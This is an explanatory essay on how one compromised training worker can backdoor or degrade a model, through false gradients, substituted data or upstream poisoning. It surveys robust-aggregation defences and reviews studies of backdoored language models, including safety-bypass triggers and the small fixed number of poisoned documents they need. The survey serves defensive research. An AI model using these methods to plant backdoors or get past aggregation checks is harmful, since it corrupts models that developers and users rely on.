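# Gradient tampering versus data poisoning by a single training worker, and which of them attestation stops

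## How one worker takes part in training, and where it can interfere

Distributed training divides the work of training a machine-learning model among many processors that run at the same time. Developers of large language models have little choice but to use it, because a single processor would take too long. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that one graphics processor (GPU) would need more than three years to train a model with 1.3 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that the model reads). Meta used 16,384 GPUs to train its much larger Llama 3 405B, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026).

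Each machine in a training cluster contributes to a result that all the others use, so an attacker who controls one machine can in principle influence the whole model. The attacker can make the machine send a false result, or have it do the correct calculation on corrupted text. One proposed check is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which device, firmware and software are running. Whether a check stops an attack depends largely on where in a training step the interference happens.

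### One training step

In data-parallel training, every worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data, called its shard. A worker may be one GPU or, if the model is too large for one GPU, a group of machines that split one copy between them.

A step begins when each worker loads its examples. The model predicts the next token at every position, and a loss function measures how far the predictions fall from the actual text. The worker then runs the calculation backwards to find out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the gradient. With N workers, and g_i as the gradient of worker i, the next operation is the all-reduce, which averages the gradients over the network and gives every worker the result:

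g = (1/N) Σ g_i

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then moves the weights a small distance against g. The simplest optimiser computes θ ← θ − η g, where θ is the weights and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step.

A model with a single weight w is enough to show the arithmetic. Let it predict w·x for an input x, let the loss be half the squared error, and let w start at 1. For an example with the correct answer y, the gradient is (w·x − y)·x. Four workers hold one example each:

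| Worker | Input x | Correct answer y | Prediction w·x | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 |

The gradients sum to −10, so the all-reduce returns their average, −2.5, to every worker. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.25, and the average loss on the four examples falls from 2.25 to about 1.68. One machine training on all four examples would reach the same weight. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks this in code with four shards. The weights match because the loss of a batch is an average over its examples, so the gradient of the batch is the average of the gradients of its equal-sized parts.

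Real steps involve far longer lists of numbers, too long for an engineer to judge by looking at them. Avesani and colleagues use the example of a small language model with about 128 million weights, trained on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens before the averaging, and the gradient it contributes takes up about 256 megabytes. *The Big Send-off* (2025) gives 4 gigabytes per step for a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number.

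Every worker applies the same average, so each worker's contribution affects every copy of the model. The all-reduce returns only the average, so a worker that receives −2.5 cannot tell which four numbers produced it. A plain average also does not limit any single contribution. If worker 4 had reported 7 instead of −3, the average would have been zero and the weight would not have changed. One response is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying gradients.

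Operators of large clusters use saved checkpoints, spare machines and automatic restarts to recover from faulty workers. Avraham and colleagues report that the Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from GPU or memory faults. These measures help when a machine stops, but a worker that keeps to the schedule and reports a plausible wrong number doesn't trigger them.

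In sharded training, which splits the model rather than the data into pieces, a worker may also store part of the weights or of the optimiser state (the record of past gradients that many optimisers keep). Under the ZeRO-1 scheme that *Canzona* (2026) describes, for example, each of R workers updates only 1/R of the weights. Corrupting the stored part would be another way to interfere with training.

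### Backdoors and ruined models

An attacker's crudest use of this influence is to ruin the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an availability attack, which degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable, and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) also considers a milder attack that only slows training, which is still costly when the model is large. Small damage is harder to notice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attack on general accuracy can go undetected for a long time. A developer who has never trained a clean version of the model has no baseline that would show the model is slightly worse.

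A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a fixed phrase in a prompt. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so standard evaluations can miss the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that switches from English to German after the trigger. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the backdoor behaviour appears. If 270 of 300 triggered prompts led to German text, the rate would be 90%.

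That number means little by itself, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more measures. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model does not switch languages. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts with a phrase that resembles the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three measures.

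A behaviour is a backdoor if it appears only under a particular condition, whatever kind of harm it does. In another of their experiments the model breaks down and produces gibberish, but only after the trigger, so a user who never types the trigger would never see the failure. The trigger can also occur naturally. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels every green car as a bird, with no mark added to the picture. They also point out that the two aims overlap, because an attack on one feature affects every test input if all of them have that feature. For a developer about to release a language model, the backdoor is probably the greater worry, because it leaves intact the scores on which the release decision depends.

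### Three points of interference

Suppose an attacker wants worker 4, whose honest gradient was −3, to contribute +1. The average would then be −1.5, and the new weight would be 1.15 instead of 1.25. The attacker can cause this at three points.

Gradient tampering means reporting a gradient other than the one the prescribed computation gives. For instance, worker 4 loads the right example but sends +1 instead of the correct gradient. The attacker needs to control the worker's software or its network connection, because someone who intercepts an update in transit can also alter it, as Avent and colleagues note. The attacker does not need access to the training data.

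In substitution at the worker, the worker runs the prescribed computation on examples other than those it was assigned. If worker 4 processes an example with x = 1 and y = 0 in place of its own, correct arithmetic gives +1. The attacker can leave the training code unchanged and needs to control only where that code gets its examples, such as the worker's local disk or the program that fetches them.

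In upstream poisoning, the attacker corrupts examples before the developer fixes the dataset. The stored example now has y = 0, and an honest worker 4 computes +1 from it. This attacker needs no access to the cluster. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who edits public web pages that developers later collect, or who infiltrates the contractors that supply examples for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. They add that the feasibility of the contractor route has been studied less.

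Once the +1 has entered the all-reduce, the three cases produce the same model. Repeating worker 4's calculation from the official dataset exposes gradient tampering and substitution, since the result is −3 instead of the reported +1, but it misses upstream poisoning, where the official dataset is itself poisoned and gives +1. A data commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset fixed in advance, also misses upstream poisoning, because the poison was already in the dataset when the developer took the fingerprint.

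Where an attacker gains access also determines what they can see and when they can act. In plain data-parallel training, a worker holds the current weights at every step, so an attacker there can watch the model and adjust. A malicious data supplier, by contrast, often has to deliver the poison once, before training begins, as Avent and colleagues observe. A worker has this advantage whether it sends false gradients or substitutes training examples, because it can adapt either attack as training proceeds. An experiment that compares an adaptive gradient attack with a fixed poisoned dataset therefore varies both the type of attack and the attacker's ability to adapt. Bouaziz and colleagues raise this problem with the earlier literature and allow both kinds of attacker to recalculate at every step.

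Published work uses other names for these attacks. Avent and colleagues call gradient tampering "model update poisoning", Shejwalkar and colleagues call it "model poisoning", and Bouaziz and colleagues call it a "gradient attack". NIST uses "model poisoning" more broadly, to include malicious code that a supplier has put into a model. "Data poisoning" usually covers both substitution and upstream poisoning. Using one term for both does little harm in discussing how bad examples affect a model, but it makes it harder to see who could have noticed them.

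### Whose data the worker processes

Much of the evidence on malicious workers comes from settings that differ from an AI company's cluster in who holds the data, so "the worker's own data" means something different in those settings.

In a data centre under one owner, the training data sit in a central store, the owner can shuffle them at will, and any worker can read any part, according to a comparison by Avent and colleagues. Software called a distributed sampler assigns each worker a slice of the data that overlaps with no other. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) describes this arrangement for a run in PyTorch, a common training library. An owner who keeps the dataset and the sampler's settings can look up which examples a given worker should have processed at any step, and a worker that substitutes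 other data departs from that record. The same holds for a company that links several of its own data centres over long distances, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* distinguishes from pooling strangers' computers.

In federated learning, by contrast, each client trains on its own data. Clients such as phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model under a central server without sharing their raw data. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. In each round, as Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its local data and returns the change in the weights, which serves as the gradient. No one assigned the client its data and no one else may read them, so there is no record against which to check for invented examples.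 Substitution and upstream poisoning are therefore no longer distinct, and the server cannot repeat the calculation because it does not have the data.

The effect of one malicious worker also depends on how many workers there are. Avent and colleagues put federations of organisations at 2 to 100 clients and federations of devices at up to ten billion. They judge that one malicious client may be insignificant among devices but could have an enormous effect among organisations. Attack papers have often assumed far more than one malicious client. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that some allow the attacker 25% of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. One compromised worker among 500 in a data centre is 0.2% of the total, well below the share in those experiments but far more than one phone in a billion.

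Differences in how data is distributed are another reason for caution in applying federated results to a data centre. Phones hold different people's text, so honest updates differ from one another, which Avent and colleagues count among the serious difficulties for robust aggregation. In a data centre, shuffled data should make honest gradients more alike and a false one easier to pick out.

Open decentralised training lies somewhere between the two. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes it as distributed training among independent collaborators who pool their computers without having to trust one another. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models from three companies in the field took about a thousandth as much computation as leading centralised ones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger run, which trained a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens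 and let anyone with the hardware take part.

The training text in that run was public, and the project assigned each participant a portion, which could overlap with other people's. Data centres also assign data to workers, but here the data sat on a stranger's machine. The organisers could not control what that machine read, so they tested updates afterwards. A validator measured how much a participant's update improved the model on a small sample of the assigned data and on a sample of other data, and gave a negative score if the update helped more on the other data. According to Lidin and colleagues, this helps prevent participants from copying one another's work. The test is a statistical check on whether someone trained on roughly the right text, which is much weaker than a record of every example.

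The *Agora* system divides the work in yet another way. Its public run trained an 8.6-billion-weight model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues explain that separate programs choose the examples and send them through the network, while each GPU machine holds only some of the model's layers. A machine holding middle layers therefore works on intermediate results that other people's machines have computed from the text, rather than on the text itself.

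## Sending a false gradient

An attacker who tampers with a gradient chooses both its direction and its length, and a plain average puts no limit on the length. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single worker can therefore make the average equal any vector. If the attacker wants the average of N gradients to be U, and the other gradients add up to S, the attacker sends N·U − S. In the four-worker example, the three honest gradients add up to −7, so an attacker who wants an average of +5 sends 4 × 5 − (−7) = 27.

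The same holds for a weighted average if every worker has a fixed, nonzero weight. Blanchard and colleagues use the distributed-computing term Byzantine for a worker that may output anything, through malice or a fault. They assume that the attacker knows every other worker's gradient. In an ordinary all-reduce, a worker receives only the average, and only after sending its own gradient, so in practice the attacker could only approximate U. But a large enough false gradient still outweighs all the others, whatever they are.

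### Capping each gradient

The simplest remedy is norm bounding, which caps the length of every gradient before the averaging. The length, or norm, of a gradient g is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖g‖. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give a formula for model updates that, with gradients and a cap of τ, becomes:

g = (1/N) Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/τ)

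The cap leaves gradients shorter than τ unchanged and scales longer ones down to length τ without changing their direction. Replacing an honest gradient a with a false gradient b changes the average by (b − a)/N. After the cap, a and b are each at most τ long, so b − a is at most 2τ long. It reaches 2τ when both have length τ and point in opposite directions. One worker can therefore move the average by at most 2τ/N, or 0.002τ when N = 1,000.

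How much a shift of 0.002τ matters depends on the length of the honest average. If all the honest gradients had length τ and pointed the same way, the average would also have length τ, and the attacker could shift it by 0.2%. Real gradients contain noise from the choice of examples, which partly cancels in the average, so the average is shorter. If the gradients were pure noise, the average of 1,000 gradients of length τ would typically be about 0.032τ long, and the attacker could shift it by about 6% of its length.

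The cap also limits each step separately, so shifts of 0.002τ in a constant direction would add up to 20τ over 10,000 steps. Honest gradients counteract any change that raises the loss on ordinary text, but a backdoor hardly affects that loss, so they do little to remove it. Norm bounding therefore prevents an attacker from taking over the model in one step, but it may not stop one who works gradually.

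Training software for large models usually clips gradients already, to keep an unusually large step from destabilising the run. But it clips the average, after the all-reduce, so one worker can still control the step's direction. Suppose 999 honest gradients have length 1 and one false gradient has length 1,000,000. The false gradient contributes a vector of length 1,000 to the average, and the honest ones together contribute at most 0.999. Clipping the average to length 1 gives a step of normal size that points almost exactly where the attacker wanted.

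Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, faced this problem when they let anyone on the internet help train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Their optimiser kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, which limits the size of the step, but they noted that one participant could still dominate its direction. They therefore rescaled all participants' updates to the same length before combining them. In their experience, this greatly reduced the effect of faulty participants and did not slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated.

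Norm bounding requires only that honest workers' gradients seldom exceed τ, because the cap distorts any that do. It does not require an honest majority, but each additional malicious worker increases the possible shift by 2τ/N.

### Comparing workers with one another

The trimmed mean handles every weight of the model separately. For weight k, it sorts the N reported numbers, drops the largest and the smallest share β of them, and averages the rest. In the notation of *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), adapted to gradients, with U_k for the numbers that remain:

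g_k = (1 / ((1 − 2β)N)) Σ x, summed over all x in U_k

In the four-worker example, worker 4 reports 7 instead of −3. With β set to a quarter, the trimmed mean drops −4 and 7 and averages −2 and −1, which gives −1.5. A report of seven million would give the same result. With four honest reports the trimmed mean is −2.5, so reporting 7 moves it by 1, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

According to *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the trimmed mean works only if the share of malicious workers is at most β, which must be below one half. The honest numbers for each weight must also have limited spread and not be too lopsided. Under such conditions, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves that the error is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order α/√n + 1/√(nN), where α is the share of malicious workers and n is the number of examples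 per worker. The first term is the attacker's contribution, which shrinks as each worker processes more examples. The second is the sampling error that remains without any attack. This rate is the best possible for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point like a bowl, but a language model's loss does not have that shape.

Multi-Krum compares whole gradients instead of single numbers. It builds on Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result. Let f be the number of malicious workers that the rule has to withstand. Krum gives each gradient a score, the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

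s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖², summed over the N − f − 2 gradients g_j closest to g_i

It then uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update and discards the others. Multi-Krum selects m gradients in this way, with indices i_1 to i_m, and averages them:

g = (1/m) (g_{i_1} + … + g_{i_m})

Suppose a fifth worker joins the four honest ones and reports a gradient of 7. With f = 1, each gradient's score covers its two nearest neighbours. The gradients −2 and −3 both score 2, while 7 scores 145. Krum breaks the tie in favour of the lower-numbered worker and returns −2.

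Krum's guarantee requires N to be larger than 2f + 2, so withstanding one malicious worker takes at least five workers. It also requires honest gradients to be independent draws from the same distribution, without much noise. For N = 1,000 and f = 1, under the condition that Blanchard and colleagues state, the typical error in each worker's gradient must be less than about 1/45 of the true gradient's length. This is hard to achieve when each worker sees only a thousandth of the batch. Blanchard and colleagues also sketched a proof for a version of Multi-Krum that repeats the whole selection m times, but left open whether picking the m best scores at once, as Multi-Krum does, is safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

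Text makes these conditions harder to meet. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) advises caution with Krum and the median (which keeps only the middle value) when the data contain many rare but important cases, as language data do. In one example, half of the data belong to one class and a quarter to another. The median and Krum then always select a gradient from one of those two classes, so the model never learns the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes simple attacks that defeat Krum and two kinds of median when honest workers hold different kinds of data. In a data centre, shuffling the data among workers removes most of this problem, and larger batches reduce the problem with rare cases.

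Even where the conditions hold, the rules guarantee only convergence. Blanchard and colleagues require the selected vector to point, on average, within a certain angle of the true gradient, so that training still reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. A backdoored model can satisfy that requirement. The rules also don't fully protect ordinary accuracy. In *Learning from History*, every robust rule tested lost significant accuracy against attacks that were coordinated over time. A later survey in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) concludes that changing the averaging rule alone is not enough and that the training algorithm must change too.

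### Why a data centre makes this awkward

The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum need each worker's gradient separately, which an all-reduce does not provide. In the common ring version, each worker adds its own numbers to a running sum and passes the sum to the next machine. From the second link onwards, the network carries sums over several workers.

Collecting the separate gradients in one place would take a lot of bandwidth and computation. For a model with a billion weights, at 4 gigabytes per gradient, 1,000 workers would send 4 terabytes to a single machine at every step. A ring all-reduce moves roughly twice the size of one gradient over each worker's link, according to Avraham and colleagues, or about 8 gigabytes here. Multi-Krum also has to compute the distance between every pair of gradients, which is about half a million pairs for 1,000 workers.

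Norm bounding looks like a better fit, because each worker contributes one term and the network only has to add them. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) shows this for a wider family of rules that clip each gradient's distance from a shared reference point. But if each worker caps its own gradient before sending it, the defence relies on the machine that the attacker controls. A separate, trusted component would have to apply or check the cap before the first addition.

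Researchers have engineered ways around this obstacle. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), each worker collects one assigned slice of the gradient from all the others, combines these slices with a clipping rule and sends back the result. By a simple count, this moves about as much data per worker as a ring all-reduce. The worker that combines a slice may itself be malicious, so workers first publish hashes, short cryptographic fingerprints, of their slices and results, which let others detect later changes. A standard all-reduce includes neither the clipping rule nor the hashes.

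Among large runs, the published examples of such limits come from open training over the internet. The 1.2-billion-weight run of Lidin and colleagues rescaled each update, as described above, and averaged the 15 best-scoring ones per round. A single participant in that group could still shift the average by up to 2/15, or 13%, of the length of an update, far more than one worker in 1,000 could. Lidin and colleagues considered more elaborate robust rules but objected that many add considerable overhead or slow training. The much larger Covenant-72B run, which they reported in 2026, scaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large update. *Agora* instead controlled admission, using a central program to verify the software package of each machine that asked to join.

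It is not publicly known whether any AI company applies robust aggregation inside its own data centre. Avraham and colleagues describe a plain gradient all-reduce as standard there, and a company that trusts its own machines has had little reason to do more. Academic tests remain small. The language experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts robust aggregation to a newer optimiser, has nine workers, two of them malicious. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* (2025) still called work on decentralised training of language models with Byzantine machines "non-existent", a slight overstatement given the open run that Lidin and colleagues had described in May.

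### The federated backdoor debate, 2018 to 2020

The experimental evidence on false updates comes mostly from federated learning, where clients send model updates instead of gradients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) began the debate with two simulated federations. In one, 100 clients trained a small image classifier, with ten taking part in each round. In the other, about 83,000 Reddit users, 100 per round, trained a next-word predictor with 10 million weights. The attacker trained a backdoored copy of the model and enlarged its update enough to survive the averaging.

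One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. That accuracy declined over the following rounds, while accuracy on the main task did not fall. A client that trained on poisoned data without enlarging its update failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also compared the two methods over repeated rounds. For images, false updates from 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoned data from 20%. For word prediction, false updates from 0.01% of the clients, or 8 out of 80,000, reached 50% backdoor accuracy. For a similar effect, data poisoning needed 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of the clients, or 2,000, according to its results section. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients as false updates did.

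Much of this advantage came from having no limit on the length of the false update. Poisoned data produced an update of ordinary size, which the other clients' updates mostly cancelled, whereas the attacker could make the false update as large as needed. The advantage also depended on the setting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues remark, without offering an experiment, that poisoned data alone "immediately breaks" synchronised training, in which every worker's gradient goes directly into the shared model. Data centres use synchronised training, so the factor of 50 or 250 is a poor guide to the difference there.

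The available defences seemed inadequate. Krum was very likely to select the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of 1,000 clients, because honest updates were widely scattered. A median-based rule reduced the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. The attack still worked against clipping combined with random noise when at least 5% of the clients in a round were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also harmed the main task.

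Sun and colleagues replied a year later with a less pessimistic result. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in the earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, which could repair the damage. The attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients, and it worked less well when that share fell below 1%.

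Norm bounding worked well in this test. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, even with one attacker in every round. A cap of 5 was too loose by itself but worked when a little random noise was added. Sun and colleagues limited their conclusion to the attacks known at the time and expected better attacks to follow.

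However, the result depended on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and found backdoor accuracy of 7% with a cap of 3 and 37% with a cap of 5. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a cap of 10 reduced backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26%. On Reddit comments, the same cap left it at 60% to 70%. The results for the three tasks are not directly comparable, since a suitable cap depends on the model, but the Reddit result is discouraging for language models.

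Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) then chose backdoors that honest data would seldom correct. In *Attack of the Tails*, the attackers targeted rare inputs, for example by trying to make the model label photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. The researchers tested five tasks, including digit recognition, the sentiment of tweets and next-word prediction, and report that the attacks needed only 0.5% to 1% of clients to be malicious. Some attackers could only change their training data, while others could send any update and kept it small enough to avoid notice.

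The comparison covered different defences and used photographs and tweets. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Altered updates |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Backdoor succeeds | Backdoor succeeds |
| Geometric median | Backdoor succeeds | Backdoor succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on photographs, succeeds on tweets | Backdoor succeeds |
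| Krum | Backdoor fails | Backdoor succeeds |

Altered updates therefore kept an advantage, but a much narrower one than in 2018. With a cap, poisoned data worked as well as altered updates, because small contributions over many rounds could build up the backdoor. Altered updates did better only under Krum and Multi-Krum, where training on poisoned data produced updates that stood out, while an attacker who could edit the update directly could make it look ordinary.

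Krum succeeded against poisoned data, but it also rejected honest clients with rare data, because a rule based on distance can barely distinguish their updates from those carrying a rare backdoor. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of the same airline's planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, Krum also rejected an honest client that held 588 photographs of a second airline's planes, and the finished model was poor at recognising those planes.

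The debate moved from whether a limit helps to which backdoors it can stop. Sun and colleagues showed that a limit protects behaviour that honest clients' data also cover, and Wang and colleagues showed that it does much less for behaviour that those data leave out. A trigger phrase for a language model is left out in this way if nobody else's text contains it. One data-centre worker among 1,000 would supply a smaller share of the updates than the attackers in these experiments did, but would do so at every step. In the sparser of Sun and colleagues' two settings, one update in 300 was malicious. Wang and colleagues mostly let one attacker take part every ten rounds, which with ten clients per round is one update in 100.

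### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Experiments on modern language models are fewer and cover fine-tuning rather than full pretraining. *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026) reports that a single malicious participant in geo-distributed training could plant a trigger that defeated the models' safety training in 80% of attempts, and that existing checks seldom detected it.

A second study, *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, concerns pipelines, which divide the model's layers among machines as *Agora* does. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), from the decentralised-training company Gensyn and several universities, split a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model into four stages and gave the attacker control of the second. The attacker altered that stage's weights while the pipeline fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

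The finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests when the prompt contained the trigger, compared with about 20% after the same fine-tuning without an attack. The attack barely changed the model's loss on held-out financial conversations, so an operator watching that loss would have seen little sign of it. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe requests.

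This attack tampers with stored weights rather than with a gradient. Unlike a worker in the federated attacks, the machine in the middle never handled the training text, so its operator could not have poisoned the data by substituting other examples. Also, only one machine held each stage, so robust aggregation would have had no other versions of the same quantity to compare. A system such as *Agora*, where several machines hold copies of every stage, could in principle make that comparison.

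Gensyn's own summary, *Backdoor in the Middle*, warns that verification based on how well the model learns may offer no security against such an attack. That applies to tests like the one in the Covenant-72B run, which score an update by its effect on the loss and so can't detect a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. The experiment was narrow. It used one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, the attacker knew the original model and exactly which layers the stage contained, and the only countermeasure tested was the final safety training.

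## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The federated experiments measured an attacker's strength as a share of the clients or updates. By that measure, one worker among 1,000 is weak, since it processes only 0.1% of the training text. Early work on poisoned pretraining data also used shares. In one study that Souly and colleagues cite, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, so a worker among 1,000 would have to poison everything it processed to match that.

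Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning should be measured by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. When they held that number fixed and increased the amount of clean text, the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. If this holds generally, a worker's small share of the data protects a model much less than it seems to.

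### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained four models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data had about 20 tokens per weight, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

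In this design, the larger models were also trained on more text. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, the researchers also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The smallest dataset was 6 billion tokens. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset. The researchers trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each case with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

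The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it on a freshly pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were at random positions in the training data.

Gibberish has high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, with p_t as the probability that the model gave to token t, it is:

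perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

A model that picked every token from 50 equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the two perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was visibly degraded by that point.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, which increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this gave it no extra protection.

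"Near-constant" in the paper's title is a fair description, but the number of documents needed did vary. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, in the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, the two largest models at 55% to 60%, and the 600-million-parameter model only at about 75%. The poisoned documents were spread evenly on average, so these points correspond to about 110, 140 to 150, and 190 of them. The smallest model, which had trained on the least clean text, learned the backdoor most slowly and ended with the weakest one. With 500 documents, the curves for the four models are hard to tell apart.

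These figures also suggest that 250 is not a sharp threshold. The researchers tested no amounts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and in the longer runs the effect often began between 100 and 200.

It is less clear why more clean text didn't dilute the poison. Larger models learn more from each example, so greater size could have offset greater dilution in the main comparison. The runs on half and twice the usual text rule this out, though only over a fourfold range. Model size stayed the same in those runs, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found the same over a much wider range in fine-tuning.

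### Batches, learning rates and order

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the researchers studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They used the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Runs with a lower percentage of poisoned examples needed more clean text to reach the same success rate.

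In further runs, the researchers put poisoned examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made them 10%, 25% or 50% of each affected batch. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. The density within them had some effect, because the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Each batch produces a single step, so packing poisoned examples together uses more of them per step. In another test that fits this explanation, they trained Pythia on batches that consisted entirely of poison. The backdoor worked well after four steps, which took about 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. The result was the same whether Pythia had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

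The poison also had little effect on ordinary performance. After five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, Pythia's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. There, the language-switching backdoor exceeded 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

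They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with n as the size of the dataset and β as the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for β shows that, for any given success rate, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. The formula is less reliable for the totals, since it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the runs took. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data or a different choice of mathematical operations could have produced another equation.

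Other training settings changed the number of poisoned documents needed far more than the amount of clean data did. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when scattered throughout fine-tuning. Placing it all at the end worked if there was enough of it and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. Poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor.

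The number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant as clean data grows, provided that the rest of the training setup stays the same. An engineer could not assume that the figure of 250 applies to a run with a different learning rate, let alone to a different backdoor.

### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. Their largest model is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3 405B, and their pretraining experiments don't include the realistic fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through.

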